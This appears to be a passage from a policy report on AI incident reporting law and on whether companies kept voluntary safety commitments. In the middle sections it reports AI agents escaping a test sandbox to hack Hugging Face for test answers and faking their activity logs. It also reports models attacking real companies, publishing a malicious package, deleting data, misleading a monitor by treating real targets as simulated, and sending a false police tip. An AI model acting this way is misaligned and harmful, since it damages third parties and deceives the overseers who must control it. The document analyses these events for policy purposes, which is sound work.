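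Officials depend on companies for information about serious incidents, because companies have most of the expertise and nearly all the records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way for California to gather evidence about risks, and that evidence can inform later laws.

### What a company does after an incident

1. Recognise it. Staff or monitoring software find the event, usually in the records of what the model did, and compare it with the legal definitions.
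2. Contain it. The company stops the test or service, cuts off the model's access and keeps the records.
3. Decide whom to tell. Victims come first, because they may need to change passwords or close a security hole. The company may also have to tell regulators or the police.
4. Report in time. The first report gives what the company knows so far and admits the gaps.
5. Follow up. The company looks for the cause, corrects earlier statements and changes its tests and safeguards.

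On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic began searching its test records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents on 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models had described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded, in the follow-up, that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

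### Definitions and deadlines

| Rules | What counts | First report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU model code | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | As under the Act |
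| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

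The deadlines generally start when the company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents can leave one unreported for months without missing a deadline.

The reports also differ in detail. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so Anthropic could have left its July diagnosis uncorrected. Under the EU model code, a company reports the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, provides updates at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

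The Canadian company from earlier sections would report to the AI Office but not to California, because its model is below SB 53's computing threshold. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and consider a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. If a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's is adopted, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with the federal rule instead.

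### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

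In all four of Anthropic's hacking cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so it did not have to escape. The table also includes the false police tip, which came from a different kind of test.

| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found it | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task | August | The affected parties |
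| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | 24 July | The company and the testing partner |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | 24 July | The company, the testing partner and the package registry |
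| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real | 24 July | The company and the testing partner |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July | By early October | The police, on 7 October |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

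The police tip did much less damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on US government websites. The company judged their impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

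Meta has also disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, according to Mission Local. The outlet also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a case in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

### Did the law require reports?

Under California's interpretation, SB 53 did not require a report in any of these cases. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the cases at Anthropic and Meta either.

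Nobody died or was injured, so only the category for deception could apply. It applies only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The OpenAI case is closer to that definition than Snow's answer suggests. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the hearing, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to establish. California could still argue that the attack did not meet the condition Arnold and Llerena considered hardest, which is showing a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

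Anthropic's four hacking cases fit the definition less well, because the company found no attempt to conceal the attacks. The police tip clearly falls outside it. The answers would probably have been the same under New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force but defines incidents in the same way.

The EU model code comes closest to requiring reports, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured. The strongest candidates for reporting are the cases involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because customers were already using both models when Anthropic found the breaches. A report would have been due by 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so Anthropic could argue that it had no duty to report. That argument is stronger for the early version of Opus 4.6 and strongest for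 the research model, which Anthropic had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same problem about the unreleased model that carried out most of OpenAI's attack. The police tip caused none of the harms on the EU's list.

### Late detection

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident. The company found it only while gathering records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

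OpenAI had warnings it could have acted on. An internal team saw models reaching the internet from the test environment in late May, and the test continued despite an alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A duty to report unexpected internet access in May might have prevented the attack in July, but only if someone had read the report and insisted on a pause.

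Companies can't rely on victims to notice incidents. Hugging Face detected its own breach, but the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Automated monitoring helps, although Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Another type of monitor, which watches and blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

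### Which events should companies report?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state definitions require companies to know too much before they report. A company may have to investigate to establish whether a model was deceptive, but officials may not know that an investigation is necessary until they receive a report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm as incidents.

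The Office of Emergency Services responds that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A very broad rule, such as one requiring Anthropic to report every form that Claude submitted by mistake, could take up much of officials' time with trivial reports and cause them to miss serious ones. A rule limited to models that enter other people's systems without permission would avoid most of this problem and would have covered all the break-ins above.

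In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

### How many reports has California received?

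California has not published a figure. Its first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The annual report will contain only anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. A total of zero could mean either that companies had ignored the law or that the definition had excluded everything that happened.

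### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has missed or decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

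SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who noticed strange network traffic would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The reported danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

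SB 53 protects staff who report to certain recipients, but private evaluators such as METR are not among them. The law might therefore not protect safety staff who told METR about a danger without also telling the authorities or their managers. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but usually only if they report to the employer or an authority before going public.

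### Public or confidential reports

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident. A confidential report to California would have prompted that search only if officials had passed the warning on. SB 53 lets them send reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers. Publication also let outside researchers ask questions that a state office might not have thought of, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from.

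Companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential. A full account can expose a victim's security holes, and Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in its October report partly for this reason. Disclosure also attracts investigators. After OpenAI published its account, California's attorney general announced an investigation and Alabama's sent a subpoena. Those inquiries may be justified, but a company that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided them. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to 18 days of activity and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and lets employees share confidential information.

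AI incident reporting could be modelled on aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes through a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. Such a system would be harder to set up for AI, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send officials a short notice while it is still containing the incident and a fuller report later. Once the victims had secured their systems, the public could get a version without their names. Anthropic did something similar in July without being legally required to. It published its account three days after it first contacted the victims, though it had not yet managed to reach one of them.

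## Checking whether international commitments were kept

Companies and governments have promised many of the measures described so far, but in agreements that carry no legal penalty. Anyone can check whether these promises were kept, because the texts and much of the evidence are public. The result depends heavily on how the checker interprets the text and what they accept as proof.

### Turning a promise into a score

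1. Copy the exact words, and note who signed, the deadline and which models the promise covers.
2. Split the promise into statements that are either true or false.
3. Decide what evidence would prove each statement before looking for it.
4. Search the company's own documents, then outside tests and news reports.
5. Record each statement as kept, partly kept, broken or not shown.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. A checker could split this promise into three statements: the company marks its images, it marks its audio, and an ordinary user can read the marks. A company that watermarks its images but does not release its detector would pass the first and might fail the third. Text from its chatbot would not count, because the promise covers only audio and visual content.

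The hardest part of checking commitments is telling which ones companies broke and which they just haven't shown they kept. A company may have a good programme for catching employees who steal models but say nothing about it in public. Scoring that promise as broken would be unfair, but scoring it as kept would give the company credit for disclosing nothing.

How much a company's failure to publish information should count against it depends on what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 was a promise to publish information (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to be open about how they carry out their safety commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.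 Withholding information without explanation is therefore closer to a breach for a company that signed in Seoul than for one that made only the White House commitments.

### What the texts contain

| Commitment | Who made it | Disclosure | Marking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 companies, joined by Apple in 2024 | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | Provenance data or watermarks for images and audio | Internal and external red-teaming |
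| Bletchley testing promise, November 2023 | Four model developers | Not part of this promise | Not part of this promise | Access for government testers before release |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments, as guidance for developers | Public reporting | Content provenance | Finding and reducing risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework; capabilities and limits | A way for users to recognise AI images and audio | Internal and external red-teaming for severe risks |
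| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, on the list of 10 November | Capabilities, limits and known risks | Nothing | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

The White House commitments were the model for many of the international ones. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins with eight existing practices that match the eight White House commitments in subject and order. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the 11 actions in the G7 code. Inflection AI, which signed the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on them.

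The new element in Seoul was a safety framework, which each company promised to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

The Paris summit gave these frameworks little attention. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that presentations about them took place in hotels around the city. Governments that signed the summit's statement agreed to "strengthen AI transparency", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. That promise fails at the second step of the method because no particular act would break it. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain refused to sign partly because the statement lacked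 "practical clarity" on global governance. The United States also refused, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against over-regulation.

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, co-hosted a session in New Delhi on its reporting system for the G7 code (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). The OECD uses the system to ask companies how they carry out the code.

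### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that led to the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

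The wording also differs. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds "verification". Anyone who wants to check in a year whether the Paris Call was kept should save a dated copy now.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI is listed as neither a signatory nor a non-signatory. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak, and the text supports the complaint. It sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and developers need only support outside evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate".

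A few of its promises can still be checked. Developers committed to having ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone can check whether the repository exists, but no deadline was set, so it is unclear when failing to create it would break the commitment.

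### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise is a better test of the method because it specified a document and a deadline. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Four companies joined the original 16, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new companies as late as 7 February 2025.

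The table combines company lists from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with the 2024 and 2025 editions of its comparison of frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before they signed in Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published only a draft by March 2025 | xAI |
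| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) had published a framework, or 11 (55%) if xAI's draft is excluded. Among the original 16 signatories, ten (63%) had published one. The March list shows that all 12 frameworks existed within about seven weeks of the deadline. A checker would need each framework's publication date to tell which companies met the deadline.

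The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original signatories had not done everything the same promise required. It named Meta and xAI among them, although METR counts both as having published. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project checked whether the company had met all the requirements. Citing only one finding could make Meta look either reliable or dishonest.

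The later evidence concerns whether companies follow their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covered eight companies in November 2025. It classed Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It classed implementation at OpenAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as still in progress, which implies that Zhipu had published a framework by then, though after the Paris deadline. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the commitments.

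Survey answers are weak evidence, because a company that admits to unfinished work gets a worse result than one that exaggerates. Eight months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. The grade is a good reason to ask for documents, but it does not prove that xAI's answer was wrong, because the index covers more than the Seoul promise. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last. Two of the three failing companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic again came first, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

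Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the first from September 2023 and the latest numbered 3.4. The Seoul text permits revisions if the company makes them public and gives its reasons. But a company could meet those conditions while weakening the framework each time, so a checker should compare every new version with the original commitment.

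OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets the company loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model, which makes compliance difficult to judge. The Seoul text makes no exception for rivals' actions. If OpenAI used the clause, a strict checker would score the promise as broken unless the risks of OpenAI's own model stayed below the threshold.

### The White House commitments

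Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of this kind. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. "Protect children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot. Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

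The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking of images and audio | 92% on average |
| Bounties and other rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
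| Protection of model parameters against theft | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | Two of 16 companies: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Sharing non-public information with government | Two of 16 companies: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Public reporting of capabilities | All 16 companies |

The high figure for marking is misleading because half of the companies did not make image or audio models and could get the points automatically. The four marking indicators were worth up to 13 percentage points of a company's total score. The eight companies that did make image or audio models averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

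Even that figure reflects what companies published more than how their products behaved. The independent count that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of image generators was done just three months after the study's cut-off, though it included many small companies that had made no commitments. The study gave Meta the maximum score for marking AI-generated content, yet content from its meta.ai site later seemed to lack signed metadata. Checkers should test the product where they can, because a published policy doesn't show that the company still follows it.

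The study gives two average scores for protecting model parameters, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. Only the first fits the other figures. There were three indicators and 16 companies, so 48 points were available. Three companies got two points each, and 11 got none. The other two scored lower than the top three, so they got at most one point each. The total is therefore at most eight points, or 16.7%.

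Low scores on that commitment are also the hardest to interpret, because a company that fully described its defences would help thieves. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three indicators with public information, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

The commitments also covered too few models, a weakness that no scoring system can fix. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to those more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company could therefore release a cheaper, weaker model without any of the promised tests and still comply.

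### The reports to the OECD

The OECD's reporting system for the G7 code opened on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Participants answer 39 questions in seven sections, including one about how they tell users that content is AI-generated.

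For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) analysed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people in the AI field and interviewed some of them. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Three were from firms with fewer than ten employees. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages.

The answers are difficult to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models and ten did both. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Several marked some questions "not applicable". If one company describes the watermark in its image generator and another describes its general policy on honesty, a reader can't tell which does more.

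Nobody certifies that the answers are true, so a report proves only that the company kept its promise to report. The OECD stresses that listing a company is not an endorsement, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and met objections when they proposed ranking the reports. The objections are understandable, since a company that wrote 60 honest pages would expose more faults than one that wrote nine.

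Bogen and colleagues found that the exercise was useful inside companies because somebody had to ask different departments what they were doing. They recommend giving the reports a clearer purpose and audience, and better verification of their contents. The OECD has since introduced a second version of the questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the new version is meant to attract a wider range of organisations, and reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review. Reports from a wider range of organisations will cover more of the industry but may be even harder to compare.

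### Testing access and shared thresholds

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access later improved, and AISI has now tested more than 30 systems. But some of those systems were already on the market, so the total doesn't show whether each of the four companies gave access before each release.

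In Seoul, 27 governments also promised each other that they would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and work on proposals over the following months (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Two and a half years later, the Paris Call still only commits its signatories to "establishing a common framework" for evaluation and risk management. Companies still set their own thresholds, and California's and OpenAI's definitions of serious harm differ widely. The governments have done worse on this promise than most of the companies they were supposed to hold to account have done on theirs.

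### Did the promises change anything?

A company that kept a commitment might have done the same thing without it. Anthropic published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before they signed. The Seoul commitments may have made it more embarrassing for these three companies to abandon their frameworks, but they cannot have been the reason the companies first adopted them.

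The other nine are better evidence that the deadline mattered. The number of published frameworks rose from three to 12 between the summit and March 2025, while no law in force required one. The companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which had already passed. But that doesn't explain why so many frameworks existed within weeks of the Paris summit, several months before the Act's rules for models began to apply.

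The White House scores are harder to attribute to signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Two extra months are unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also had the six highest scores. The study has no figures from before 2023 or from companies that didn't sign, so it can't measure what the commitments changed.

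Laws may also explain conduct that companies report under a voluntary code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that the companies, in their reports to the OECD, emphasise the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. If a company watermarks its images to comply with Article 50 and then mentions the watermark in its report, the watermark is mainly a result of the law rather than the G7 code.

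Several of the promises have since become legal duties:

| Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mark images and audio | Required by the AI Act, California and China, with different methods |
| Publish a safety framework | Required of large frontier developers in California |
| Report what a model can do | Required by the AI Act, mainly to regulators and customers, and by California in public reports |
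| Protect model parameters | Required by the AI Act for models with systemic risk |
| Let governments test before release | Voluntary in Britain and, on paper, in the United States |

Safety frameworks have the clearest path from promise to law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly builds on these documents and includes them in reporting requirements. California's legislators could require a document that several companies had already written, which made it harder to argue that the task was impossible. Marking has a different history, because the EU was already planning transparency rules when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments.

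### Do soft commitments build norms or delay laws?

Supporters see voluntary commitments as a first step. When companies signed commitments in Seoul, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called them an important step towards international governance but added that regulation would have to accompany them (Tech Monitor, 2024). Governments can agree on a voluntary text in months, companies can try out different methods, and the same text can apply in countries with very different legal systems. The G7 process now has a group of supporters from 57 countries.

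The idea has also spread to countries outside these agreements. China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror those made in Seoul, according to a Carnegie article cited on METR's page on company frameworks. This is good evidence that companies now use similar language, but weaker evidence that they act alike, given DeepSeek's failing grade in July.

Critics reply that promises let companies look responsible while legislators wait. An opinion piece in Deccan Herald, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, compares AI with cars, noting that thousands of people died before seatbelts became compulsory. The Midas Project argues that a company gets good publicity on the day it signs, and few people check again after the deadline. Wang and colleagues warn that signing can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

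The charge that these promises delayed legislation is weak in the EU and California, which passed laws while companies were making the promises. California's law also borrowed from them. The charge is stronger in Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second but still has no AI law. Its government wants to agree international principles first, so the country could wait years for an agreement that British courts may not be able to enforce.

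Voluntary promises also seem to be less effective than a credible threat of fines. Nine new safety frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline, but eight signatories had not published a suitable one by March 2025, and they faced no penalty. When the EU's power to fine companies over training data summaries took effect in August 2026, many missing summaries appeared within days. The comparison is rough, because a summary on a standard form is easier to write than a safety framework.

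### The British and UN proposals

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The planned agreement, which the UK Prime Minister's Office calls the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

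Both forums include the United States and China, which are missing from the Paris Call. Getting them to sign may require softer wording, but soft wording can contain very little, as "strengthen AI transparency" shows. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as success, assign each duty to the companies it suits, and make public checking possible. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it has done for each promise and what it changed as a result. To follow these recommendations, the Manchester Compact would need to give a date and a named document for each of its four subjects.
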